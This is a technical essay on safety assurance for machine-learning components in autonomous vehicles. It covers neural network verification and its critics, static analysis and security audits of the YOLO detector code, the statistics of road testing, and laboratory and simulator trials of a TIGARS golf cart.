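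The lookup table made these checks possible because it recorded what the networks were supposed to do. It also helped that the inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities. Bloomfield and colleagues considered Reluplex promising for systems as well specified as this, and expected that some planning software in autonomous vehicles would qualify. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives an example of the kind of property that could be proved: when a vehicle is near an obstacle, its controller does not choose the action that would cause a collision. But a planner gets its information about obstacles from the perception system. A proof that the golf cart's planner always brakes for a reported pedestrian does not cover pedestrians that YOLO fails to report.

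Even for ACAS Xu, a safety case would need further side claims. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with other work to prove this. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

### Objections to pointwise robustness

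Nobody could write down what a person looks like to a camera, so most researchers instead verified pointwise robustness, which requires only an image and a radius. Khlaaf and Ryan objected to pointwise robustness on several grounds.

They argued that the choice of radius is arbitrary. An engineer cannot determine from the road whether to let pixels change by 1% or 5%. The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu, where a small change to an input is a small change in speed or direction, which an engineer can compare with the accuracy of the sensors.

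They also objected that engineers cannot list all the images a vehicle will encounter. A proof about 1,000 stored photographs covers only a small neighbourhood of similar images around each one. A new pedestrian in a different coat and place will produce an image far outside all of these neighbourhoods. Verification researchers accept this point. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers usually want to understand robustness across all relevant neighbourhoods rather than in a single one.

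They next objected that mathematical distance is a poor guide to what people see. Two images can be equally far from an original even though one looks identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. The evidence they cited concerns average squared error. If distance instead means the largest change to any pixel, and the radius is tiny, every image in the neighbourhood looks the same as the original, but many others that also look the same fall outside it. For example, if the camera moves so that the picture shifts by one pixel, the values along every sharp edge may change greatly, but a person would hardly notice.

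Finally, an attacker has easier options than making an undetectable change. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign, and it doesn't matter if the cover is visible. Khlaaf and Ryan cited work by Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, who had looked for a compelling case where an attacker needed the change to be undetectable, but found none. This is a strong argument against treating pointwise robustness as a measure of security. It doesn't apply to accidental disturbances such as electrical noise in a camera.

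They therefore concluded that they "fail to see the claim" about an autonomous system's safety that pointwise robustness would support. Another reason to agree is that the definition of pointwise robustness does not mention the correct answer, so a network that labels every image "road" is robust on every image.

### Replies from verification researchers

The best reply is from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), who used robustness evidence in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* to support a claim about how often a classifier fails. Two of them worked at the defence laboratory Dstl, and the team wrote its safety case in CAE.

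The method divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it estimates the chance that an input in real use falls there and the proportion of the cell that the network gets wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. Suppose 90% of inputs fall in cells where the network gets 0.1% wrong, and 10% in cells where it gets 2% wrong. The probability of error is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or about three errors per thousand inputs.

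This approach answers several of the objections. Each cell is small enough that everything in it should have the same correct label, which gives a reason for the choice of radius. The engineers need only estimate how likely each kind of future input is, rather than list the inputs themselves. The calculation also includes the correct answer.

However, to get this result, Dong and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of pointwise robustness with a proportion. They agreed with earlier researchers that a binary verdict on extreme cases is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". Their result also depends on knowing which inputs the vehicle will meet, the same side claim that test photographs require. And dividing each of n inputs into ten gives 10ⁿ cells, which is too many to examine one by one for an image.

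Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, addressed the objection about human perception. They replaced the small change to every pixel with effects that occur on roads, such as haze. In their model, haze of density ε and colour C turns a pixel value x into

(1 − ε)x + εC

At a haze density of ε = 0 the picture is clear, and at ε = 1 it is a solid colour. A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer for every density up to some limit, and an engineer can look at a picture at that limit and judge whether haze that thick is likely.

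Paterson and colleagues compared two small networks that read German speed-limit signs. On one image, both networks tolerated ordinary pixel changes up to the same radius, 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to a density of 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. On another image, the network with the smaller pixel radius tolerated more haze. They concluded that ordinary pointwise robustness is "insufficient" for judging how networks cope with such conditions.

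The TIGARS note's verdict is right about the usual form of the property but too sweeping about the general idea. A claim such as "uniform haze up to density 0.4 does not change the reading of these 30 signs" is meaningful and could be used in a safety case, but it is very narrow. Paterson and colleagues ran the formal proofs only on their two smallest networks, which read 82% and 85% of clear signs correctly. They relied on tests for the network that reached 99%.

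Another line of work tries to avoid listing inputs by proving global robustness, which limits how much a network's output can differ between any two nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues checked this by running two copies of a network side by side, which doubled the number of units, and they succeeded only on small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same problem. A proof of global robustness would cover unseen images but would not show that the network's answers are correct.

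### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 13 tools were ranked a year later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. α,β-CROWN calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the values in a network. If those limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into cases and tries again.

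The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. ACAS Xu is now a standard exercise with a limit of 116 seconds for each check, while the original checks took from seconds to days. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a classifier for use in space. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original algorithm to convolutional networks, the type that many vision systems use.

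The 2020 complaint that these methods could handle only tiny networks is therefore out of date, although the network sizes can mislead. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters, but it appears in only 18 tasks, and in some of them only one pixel may change. The competition's version of YOLO has a much smaller core network than the original and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object when the pixels change slightly. This is pointwise robustness for an object detector, and proving it does not show whether the detector finds the other people in the picture.

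Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied the competition with six classifiers trained with the best current methods for provable robustness. Four sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cars and birds, and the other two use 200 classes. One ten-class network, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer both correct and robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. These figures are too low for a pedestrian detector used on roads.

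Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, and an unfinished new tool 955 times, partly because of a late bug. A safety case that uses a proof therefore needs a side claim that the verifier is sound. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make that claim much easier to support.

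### Specifications for perception

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) still describes research as concentrating on pointwise robustness, because stating what a network should do is often impractical. It calls for more expressive specification languages. The competition's new language, VNN-LIB 2.0, partly meets this need by allowing properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. This helps engineers who already know which properties they want to specify, but for a network that processes camera images, the difficulty is working out what those properties should be.

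Some of the competition's tasks are meant to describe the physical world, including a set about a camera that moves slightly indoors. The proofs for that set cover movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which the golf cart travels in under four millionths of a second at 10 km/h.

A set from Stony Brook comes closer to a real specification. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead, given the vehicle's distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The combined network has a distance as both input and output, so it is easy to write the requirement that the estimate must stay close to the true value. A verifier can check this for every image that the first network can generate within a chosen range.

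This makes it possible to apply the method that worked for ACAS Xu to perception, but the proof then also relies on the claim that the images the first network generates include everything the camera will see on the road. No verifier can prove that claim, because doing so would require the same description of real scenes that was missing in the first place. Engineers would have to support it by comparing generated images with real ones, so their evidence would again depend on which real images they had collected.

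## Checking the code around a neural network: the YOLO object detector

A proof about a neural network treats it as a mathematical function and assumes that the program running it loads the right weights, passes on each camera image intact and does the arithmetic correctly. An ordinary programming fault can break any of these steps, even if the network is good.

In most software, engineers can work out what a fault would do because each variable has a recognisable purpose. If a payroll program reads one number past the end of a list, for example, somebody's pay comes out wrong. In a neural network, a number read by the same mistake may become one of millions of factors in a multiplication. In the fourth of the TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, Khlaaf and Ryan pointed out that the effect depends on how sensitive the network is to that number.

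The earlier classifier answers "person" when 2a − b is above zero. A fault can change the weight 2 without stopping the program. At the input (1, 1), changing the weight to 1.9 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, and the answer stays the same. Changing it to zero lowers the score to −1, and the classifier labels the person "road".

Arithmetic errors can also spread unnoticed. Dividing zero by zero in floating-point arithmetic gives a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and most further calculations with NaN also give NaN. The test "is NaN less than 5?" comes out false, so a controller that brakes when the distance is less than 5 m will not brake when the distance is NaN. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs they had found in real autonomous systems. Khlaaf and Ryan cited one of their examples, a robot that could accelerate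 uncontrollably because of a NaN. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues added that testers who watched only for crashes would have missed a large proportion of the bugs in mature systems.

### Static analysis of YOLO

Static analysis means examining code for faults without running it. Khlaaf and Ryan tried it on YOLO because its source code is public and because Witz and Nagoya University had used YOLO in an early prototype of the golf cart's speed control. They ran the C and C++ code through Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool that many developers of high-integrity software use. The tool also checks code against the MISRA guidelines, a set of rules for using C in critical systems.

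The analysis covered the main program, which loads the weights and labels an image, and the libraries for training, image handling and matrix calculations. Khlaaf and Ryan also included outside code for NVIDIA graphics processors and for a live webcam, to look for faults that arise when parts of a program run at the same time.

| Finding | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Memory leaks: the program opens files or reserves memory and does not release them | Crashes, unpredictable behaviour or corrupted data |
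| Many unchecked calls to free(), which releases memory | Wrong but plausible weights |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code, including the calculation of the network's error | A crash, if the system trains while in use |
| Unsafe handling of files and memory buffers | An opening for an attacker to redirect files or overwrite memory |
| Breaches of MISRA rules 21.17 and 21.18 | Undefined behaviour, crashes or failure to start |
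| Conflicting access to an image buffer | A corrupted picture, with missed or imaginary objects |

The calls to free() are among the more worrying findings because the damage could go unnoticed. If the program frees the memory holding a layer's weights and then keeps using it, another part of the program may have stored its own numbers there. The 2019 article by Bloomfield and colleagues described the fault as a failure to check the data that free() returns, but free() returns nothing. The 2020 note refers instead to whether the call is valid, which makes sense.

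The note is less reliable on the MISRA rules. It links breaches of rule 21.18 to memory leaks, but *MISRA C:2012 Rule 21.18*, by Polyspace's maker, MathWorks, explains that the rule prevents a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. For example, copying four characters into a space for three overwrites whatever comes next. Rule 21.17 forbids similar errors in functions that handle text, according to IAR's *MISRAC2012-Rule-21.17_a*. Khlaaf and Ryan proposed monitoring whether YOLO is still running and switching to a safe state if it stops. This would deal with a crash, but it wouldn't help if YOLO kept running on overwritten weights.

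Khlaaf and Ryan called the study preliminary. They did not show that any of the faults changed a detection, or report how many warnings were false alarms. They next planned a structured walkthrough of the code to find out which key functions the bugs affected. They also wanted to know whether mathematical bugs in the training code had already affected the network. Such bugs matter even for a vehicle that never trains on the road, because it loads weights that the training code produced.

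A clean report from the tool would not have proved the code safe either. MathWorks notes that Polyspace reports no breach of rule 21.18 when it has no size information for the blocks. In a safety case, the study's results could support a claim that developers had looked for certain kinds of fault and corrected those they found, but a claim that none remain would need stronger evidence.

### From an image buffer to a road hazard

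The conflict over the image buffer is the easiest fault to trace from the code to its effect on the road. It occurs in a demonstration program that detects objects in live video. In an older copy of this program, ROS's *demo.c*, one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) fetches the next picture while another looks for objects in the current one and the main program displays an earlier one. The threads and the main program pass pictures through shared variables without locks, and the code relies on the main program waiting for both threads to finish before it moves each picture to the next stage.

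Suppose a developer adapts the demonstration for a vehicle and, to save time, removes the wait. The camera can then write a new picture into memory while YOLO is still reading the old one. YOLO receives the top of one picture and the bottom of another, so a person crossing the road appears with the head and legs out of line. If YOLO fails to recognise the person, it sends the speed control no warning for that picture.

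One missed picture may do little harm, since the next arrives a fraction of a second later. Khlaaf and Ryan therefore wrote that the danger may depend on repeated failures. But the team also proposed that the cart brake only after several signals in a row, which would make repeated failures matter more. If the cart needed three signals in a row and every third picture were corrupt, the count would never reach three. At 10 km/h, the cart would cover 8 m in under three seconds without braking for the person.

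The lidar might still stop the vehicle. In the golf cart, the lidar is part of a safety monitor that can override the rest of the system, so a collision would require a second failure. Khlaaf and Ryan did not report that the cart ran the demonstration program. They assumed that a developer might use the program to show YOLO's output to a car's operator, who could lose confidence in a corrupted display and take control.

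### The claim about Python

Many machine learning developers work in Python rather than C. The 2019 article acknowledged that Python prevents some of the errors found in YOLO, but its claim that "no static analysis techniques or tools exist" for Python code was already wrong when it appeared.

ETH Zurich had already published Nagini, a tool that proves properties of Python code, in 2018. According to *pyeb* (2025), Nagini can check that a program uses memory safely, finishes, avoids deadlock and produces the results its specification requires. *Static Value Analysis of Python Programs by Abstract Interpretation* (Fromherz, Ouadjaout and Miné, 2018) presented a way to analyse the values in a Python program without running it. Dolby and colleagues at IBM had also built a tool for machine learning code.

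The 2020 note makes a weaker claim but is inconsistent. It describes such techniques as "almost non-existent", mentions type checkers, and then says that no methods exist "beyond simple linter analyses" (a linter looks for common mistakes and poor style). The collection's opening summary again says that formally based techniques for Python are not available.

Khlaaf and Ryan's explanation of why Python is difficult is better supported. A variable declared as a whole number in C stays one, but in Python the same name can refer to a number on one line and a piece of text on the next, so it is hard for a tool to work out what each operation will do. Nagini avoids much of this difficulty by requiring programmers to state the types. Khlaaf and Ryan also observed that nobody had fully defined the meaning of Python programs, and *Gradual Soundness* (2022) reported the same two years later.

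*Ariadne* (Dolby, Shinnar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early IBM tool for catching errors that leave a program running but make its results meaningless. The paper's example program receives each picture of a handwritten digit as a row of 784 numbers and rearranges it into 28 rows of 28. If a programmer wrote 14 rows of 56 by mistake, the total would still be 784, and Python would keep running with a scrambled picture. Ariadne tracks what each dimension of the data represents, which could expose the mismatch. But it covered only four functions of TensorFlow, a large machine learning library, and according to *ShapeFlow* (2020), programmers could not use it for most substantial TensorFlow code.

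A fair version of the 2019 claim would have been that no available tool could verify a typical machine learning program in Python. Such a program also does much of its arithmetic in libraries built from C, C++ or graphics-processor code, where memory errors can still occur. Monat's *Static Type and Value Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs* (2021) addressed part of this problem by analysing Python together with the C libraries it calls.

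### Later audits

In 2023 Khlaaf returned to YOLO at the security company Trail of Bits, as a co-author of *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023). The team examined a later version of YOLO that other researchers had developed in Python. They spent two engineer-weeks studying possible threats and two more reviewing the code, reading parts of it by hand and running static analysis tools for Python, including Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit.

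Crighton and colleagues reported twelve findings, five of them high-severity, and judged the code unsuitable for autonomous vehicles. One high-severity finding concerns the file that describes the network's layers. YOLOv7 passes text from this file to eval(), a function that runs text as Python code. If an attacker replaces a layer's numbers with a command, the computer runs it. They rated all five high-severity flaws as difficult to exploit. Several require an attacker to first get a malicious version of a file onto the victim's machine, although developers often download files of this kind from public websites.

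Even without an attacker, poor input checking could lead to a division by zero that halts the server running the network. The project also had no unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

The most important finding for a safety case concerns tracing, which YOLOv7 uses to prepare a network for deployment. Tracing runs the network on an example input and records the operations, so it leaves out any path the code would take only for other inputs. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) describes an input for which the original and traced networks gave different outputs. Test results for the original network therefore do not automatically apply to the traced one. A substitution step from one network to the other needs a side claim that they behave alike, and that claim was false for YOLOv7.

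Trail of Bits stressed that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype, but noted that companies had adopted it for products. Its maintainers did not respond, and the faults remained when Trail of Bits published the review in November 2023. *Moving Forward* (2024) reports that version 9.0 of Apollo, Baidu's autonomous driving system, processes camera images with a model based on YOLO. Apollo does not necessarily contain the code that Trail of Bits reviewed.

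The weaknesses extend beyond YOLO. Alpha-Omega audited popular open-source AI projects and also found poor security practices. Developers often store weights in pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them, and scanners can fail to catch the dangerous ones. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three critical flaws in one such scanner, PickleScan, that let malicious models get past it.

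### Rewriting the code or proving it correct

Khlaaf and Ryan advised organisations to consider rewriting deployed safety-critical software in a verifiable language if no suitable tools for Python were available. Rewriting is sensible for a small program that decides when to brake, but harder to justify for a whole machine learning system.

Moving from Python to C would replace one set of faults with another, as the YOLO study shows. Khlaaf and Ryan warned that developers must understand the problems that C and C++ bring. Rewriting the code would also leave the weights unchanged, including any damage from faulty training code. The developers would then need evidence that the new program behaves like the old one, or they would have to repeat their tests.

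Verifying the Python code directly has become more practical since 2020. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, Lwin (2026) proved properties of 25 pieces of Python code from seven projects, including PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and vLLM and SGLang, which run language models. VeriPy translates annotated Python into the languages of two proof tools, Dafny and Lean. Programmers or AI agents write the annotations and supporting proofs, and the tools check them.

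Verification still takes a lot of effort. One PyTorch example, 94 lines of Python that check how a program has divided up its data, needed 45 lines of specifications and hints, plus 357 lines of supporting material for Dafny or 1,759 for Lean. Lwin selected the components and does not present them as typical of Python projects.

VeriPy can also compare two versions of a function, which is the kind of evidence a rewrite needs. It tries to prove that, for every input x:

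if the old version accepts x, the new version accepts x and gives the same result.

Four of an early set of ten comparisons succeeded, and in two of those the code had not changed. The successful cases were small functions for tasks such as converting numbers to text. An object detector is much larger and relies on floating-point arithmetic, often performed on a graphics processor.

These proofs apply to VeriPy's translation of the code, and nobody has proved that the whole translation is correct. An audit also found that a supporting file could introduce a false assumption into Lean. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean accepted the proof and VeriPy reported the property as proved. Lwin has since corrected the fault, but these proofs need the same side claim about the tool as proofs about networks.

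AI models can now write the specification too. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes how a model turns a written requirement into a specification for Nagini, then writes Python code to satisfy it. Another step checks the specification against the requirement. That check is essential because if the model turns "stop within 5 m" into "start braking within 5 m", the code could satisfy the specification and the vehicle could still hit the pedestrian.

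## Testing: a laboratory, a simulator and miles on the road

A vehicle whose code and neural network have passed every check can still hit somebody, because its parts also have to work together on a real road. Road trials test all the parts together, but fatal accidents are so rare that even a very long trial without one is weak evidence that the vehicle is safe.

### The arithmetic of road testing

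Suppose that on every mile a vehicle has the same small chance F of causing a death, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance that it completes n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, a developer must drive far enough that a vehicle with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. That distance is

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

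In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, the developer needs about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock published these calculations in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

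The calculation assumes that the vehicle never changes, that every mile is equally dangerous, that nobody dies during the trial and that researchers know the exact death rate for human driving. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that this rate changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

A vehicle as safe as the average driver would almost certainly fail this test, because about three people would die over that distance. A vehicle ten times safer would pass about three times in four. Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. A vehicle 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Testing for less serious accidents takes far less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the vehicle's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

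The fifth of the TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues relies on the RAND study but gives the death rate for human drivers as 2 to 3 per billion miles, roughly a quarter of RAND's figure. At that rate, the required distance rises to between 1 and 1.5 billion miles, which strengthens the note's conclusion that developers also need other evidence.

### Combining a trial with prior confidence

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the trial. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) added that knowledge through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The team came from Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, where researchers had developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactor protection.

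Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the results of the trial. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the vehicle's failure rate is below the limit, whereas RAND uses it to mean that a vehicle at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing.

Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior. If they choose a convenient distribution, they add assumptions they cannot defend, and when a trial has few or no failures, those assumptions largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest confidence after the trial, so the result cannot be too optimistic as long as the partial belief is sound.

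When nobody has died in the trial, this worst-case prior contains only two possible vehicles. One has a death rate of exactly ε, so it barely meets the goal. The other has a rate just above p, the limit in the developer's claim, so it barely fails. These two vehicles are as similar as the partial belief allows, which means that a clean record does the least to tell them apart. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence after n miles is

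c = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

and the distance needed to reach confidence c is

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

In the published example, the developer aims for a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers but wants to claim only that it is at least as safe as they are. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, the developer needs 69 million miles of driving instead of 275 million.

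| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues published the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. As the last row shows, someone who is already 95% sure needs no test miles, while someone who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. Most of the argument for the saving therefore depends on the prior, and Zhao and colleagues said that how to support such strong prior beliefs was an unsolved problem. They suggested that a simple safety monitor, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, could provide part of the support.

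A single death greatly increases the mileage required. If the developer has the same 90% prior confidence and wants to claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles, it needs about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, it needs 3.9 billion, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The increase is so large because the worst-case prior changes to one in which a vehicle that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the team considered possible. Under that prior, a death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet the goal.

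The method shares RAND's assumption that the miles are independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. A long run of successes might then mean only that the tests resembled one another, and further successes can eventually reduce the assessor's conservative confidence. This does not happen if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults. That belief is plausible for a simple reactor protection system but would be hard to defend for YOLO.

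In their report for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) concluded that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce testing to a feasible amount for a vehicle that engineers already trust. But their graph starts from a belief that the vehicle fails less than once in 10,000 miles. A developer who is 90% confident of this before testing needs about 830 miles of driving, instead of 3,000, to claim less than one failure per 1,000 miles. That is a realistic trial for an inspection robot whose failures do little harm. For a car, one death per 1,000 miles would be about 90,000 times the average driver's rate, so the graph is of little use for assessing the risk of deaths on public roads.

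### Updates, new cities and growing fleets

If a developer changes a vehicle's software partway through a trial, the results no longer all apply to the same system. Bloomfield and colleagues expected frequent updates to make the necessary testing prohibitive. They also thought that reusing results from earlier versions of a machine learning component was probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain how such components reach their answers.

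Zhao and colleagues calculated how much driving a new version would need if engineers were fairly confident that it was no worse than the old one, which had already driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The 80% figure is so high because the engineers have no direct belief about the new version's safety, only a comparison that has a one in five chance of being wrong.

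The same calculation applies when a vehicle moves to another city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure in its new surroundings. Adding 1,000 successful scenarios from the old surroundings raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. More driving in the old city cannot establish the claim "no worse than before", which is the side claim of a substitution step in a safety case.

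*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022; first released in 2021) sets a more modest target. It calculates the chance that a fleet will get through a limited period, such as the next year, without an accident. If the risk is acceptable, the fleet continues operating, and each safe period helps to justify a larger one.

As a simplified example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a shuttle has no fault that could cause an accident, and it has covered 10,000 miles safely. If it does have such a fault, a high accident rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low rate would be unlikely to cause one soon. The worst case is a rate in between, about one accident per 14,000 miles, which gives a 2.6% chance of an accident in the next 10,000 miles. Over the next 50,000 miles, the worst-case chance is 6%, so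 a fleet that drives five times as far in its second year as in its first takes on more than twice the risk of one that drives the same distance in both years. Bishop and colleagues proposed limiting fleet growth to keep this risk within an agreed bound.

In the simplified version, one accident caused by the shuttle would prove that it has a fault, and the 90% confidence would no longer hold. The approach also exposes other road users to risk while the company gathers evidence. That is easier to justify for a truck in a closed mine than for a car on a city street.

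### Disengagements and detection rates

Because deaths are rare, developers also count more frequent events. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report disengagements, in which the backup driver takes over or the system gives up control. The Dstl report notes that the best company had 76 disengagements per million miles in 2019, down from 195 in 2016. American cars had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. Simulations by Google and its successor Waymo suggested that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision, but there was no similar estimate for automatic ones.

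The fall from 195 to 76 doesn't necessarily mean that the vehicles became safer. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that the reports don't record road types, that backup drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a vehicle, and that some companies leave out disengagements they consider unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2019 that using the rate as a measure of safety would encourage companies to improve the rate instead of safety. They fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and estimated a typical gap of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. The estimate could help in planning tests but could not support a safety claim, because the latest software change might break the trend and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

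Developers can also measure how often a detector finds its target objects. In one study cited in the Dstl report, YOLO found at most 89% of the traffic lights in pictures from San Diego. In another, a version of YOLO scored 0.85 out of 1 for average precision (a measure that penalises both missed lights and false detections) on German pictures, but only 0.51 on American ones. When the software also had the expected positions of the lights, it correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres.

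These percentages do not translate directly into accident rates, because missing a light in one picture matters little if YOLO detects it in the next. But misses may persist across pictures. The best pedestrian tracker in the report missed 24% of people in individual pictures and failed to follow 22% of people for most of the time they were in view. If the misses had been random, it would have followed almost everyone for most of that time.

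### The golf cart on a rolling road

The TIGARS team ran its own tests early in the golf cart's development. Philippa Ryan and Gareth Fletcher of Adelard and Kazuki Imai of Witz described them in the fifth TIGARS note. In the laboratory, the cart drove in place on rollers while the team put flat panels showing a person or a car in front of it. The room was small, so the team reduced the cart's speeds and braking distances in proportion.

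With nothing ahead, the cart accelerated to its planned maximum speed and held that speed. This supported the claim that its basic speed control worked, at least on rollers.

The next claim was that the cart would slow down for a vehicle ahead and speed up again when the gap widened. To test it, the team used a panel with the back of a car printed on a large white background. YOLO often labelled the whole panel "bed", and it sometimes labelled laboratory equipment "fridge". It detected the car so rarely that the team could hardly test the claim.

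The mistaken labels refute any claim that YOLO recognises a car whatever its background, but not a claim about real cars on real roads, because a printed car surrounded by white space is a poor substitute for a real one. Ryan and colleagues thought YOLO had probably learned from pictures with a different context. They suggested printing a road behind the car, or removing "bed" from the possible answers, since "car" was often YOLO's second or third choice. Printing a road would make the test more realistic, but removing "bed" would change the system to suit the test, and the developers would then have to check what the cart does when a mattress lies in the road.

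In these tests, the team discovered that a single brake signal forced the cart to stop, which the cart's documentation did not mention. The software sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close and sent the signal. The forced stop refutes the claim that the cart adapts smoothly to the vehicle ahead, and improving the laboratory would not change that. How often the cart would brake by mistake on a road is less certain, because its distance sensors were fairly accurate at the distances in the original specification but their readings varied widely at the shorter distances the team had to use.

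The lidar serves as a safety monitor, which includes covering the camera's blind spot. In the most serious test result, it either missed an obstacle at one position in the blind spot or measured the distance to it poorly. This refutes the claim that the lidar covers the whole blind spot. The team then moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it and continued testing. This was a reasonable way to test the braking, but the later runs provide no evidence about the original position. Even after the move, according to the lidar log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and the team had not yet found out why.

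### The golf cart in a simulator

The team also tested the control software in a simulator called ViViD, which generated a virtual road and sensor data. The simulated lidar was too slow to run in full, so they used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They argued that this made no difference to their test cases, but it means the tests cannot support a claim about a person approaching from the side.

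Even on a powerful computer, the system could process only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so it was about three seconds behind after one minute and half a minute behind after ten. A test with that delay cannot show whether the cart brakes in time, because the simulator may have caused a late stop, and even a correct stop would not reflect the real vehicle's timing.

The timing also varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. They tried to synchronise the lidar and camera data by waiting for the slower of the two, but this solved only part of the problem. Repeatability matters most after a software change, when engineers normally rerun the old tests to check that nothing has broken and attribute any new result to the change. In ViViD, a new result could also have come from a difference in timing.

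The three main problems found in the laboratory (the poor detection of cars, the forced stop and the missed obstacle) did not appear in ViViD. The simulator tests concentrated on the control software, and ViViD represented the off-the-shelf equipment as the team had wrongly assumed it would behave. Clean simulator results could therefore support a claim that the control software works if the equipment behaves as assumed, but a side claim would have to cover the equipment.

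Many of the faults the team found had nothing to do with machine learning. They reduced confidence in the tests, so the team could not be sure that even an expected result was trustworthy. Ryan and colleagues recommended that developers state what each kind of simulation is for, establish how far they can trust it, and justify any change they make to the vehicle to suit the test.

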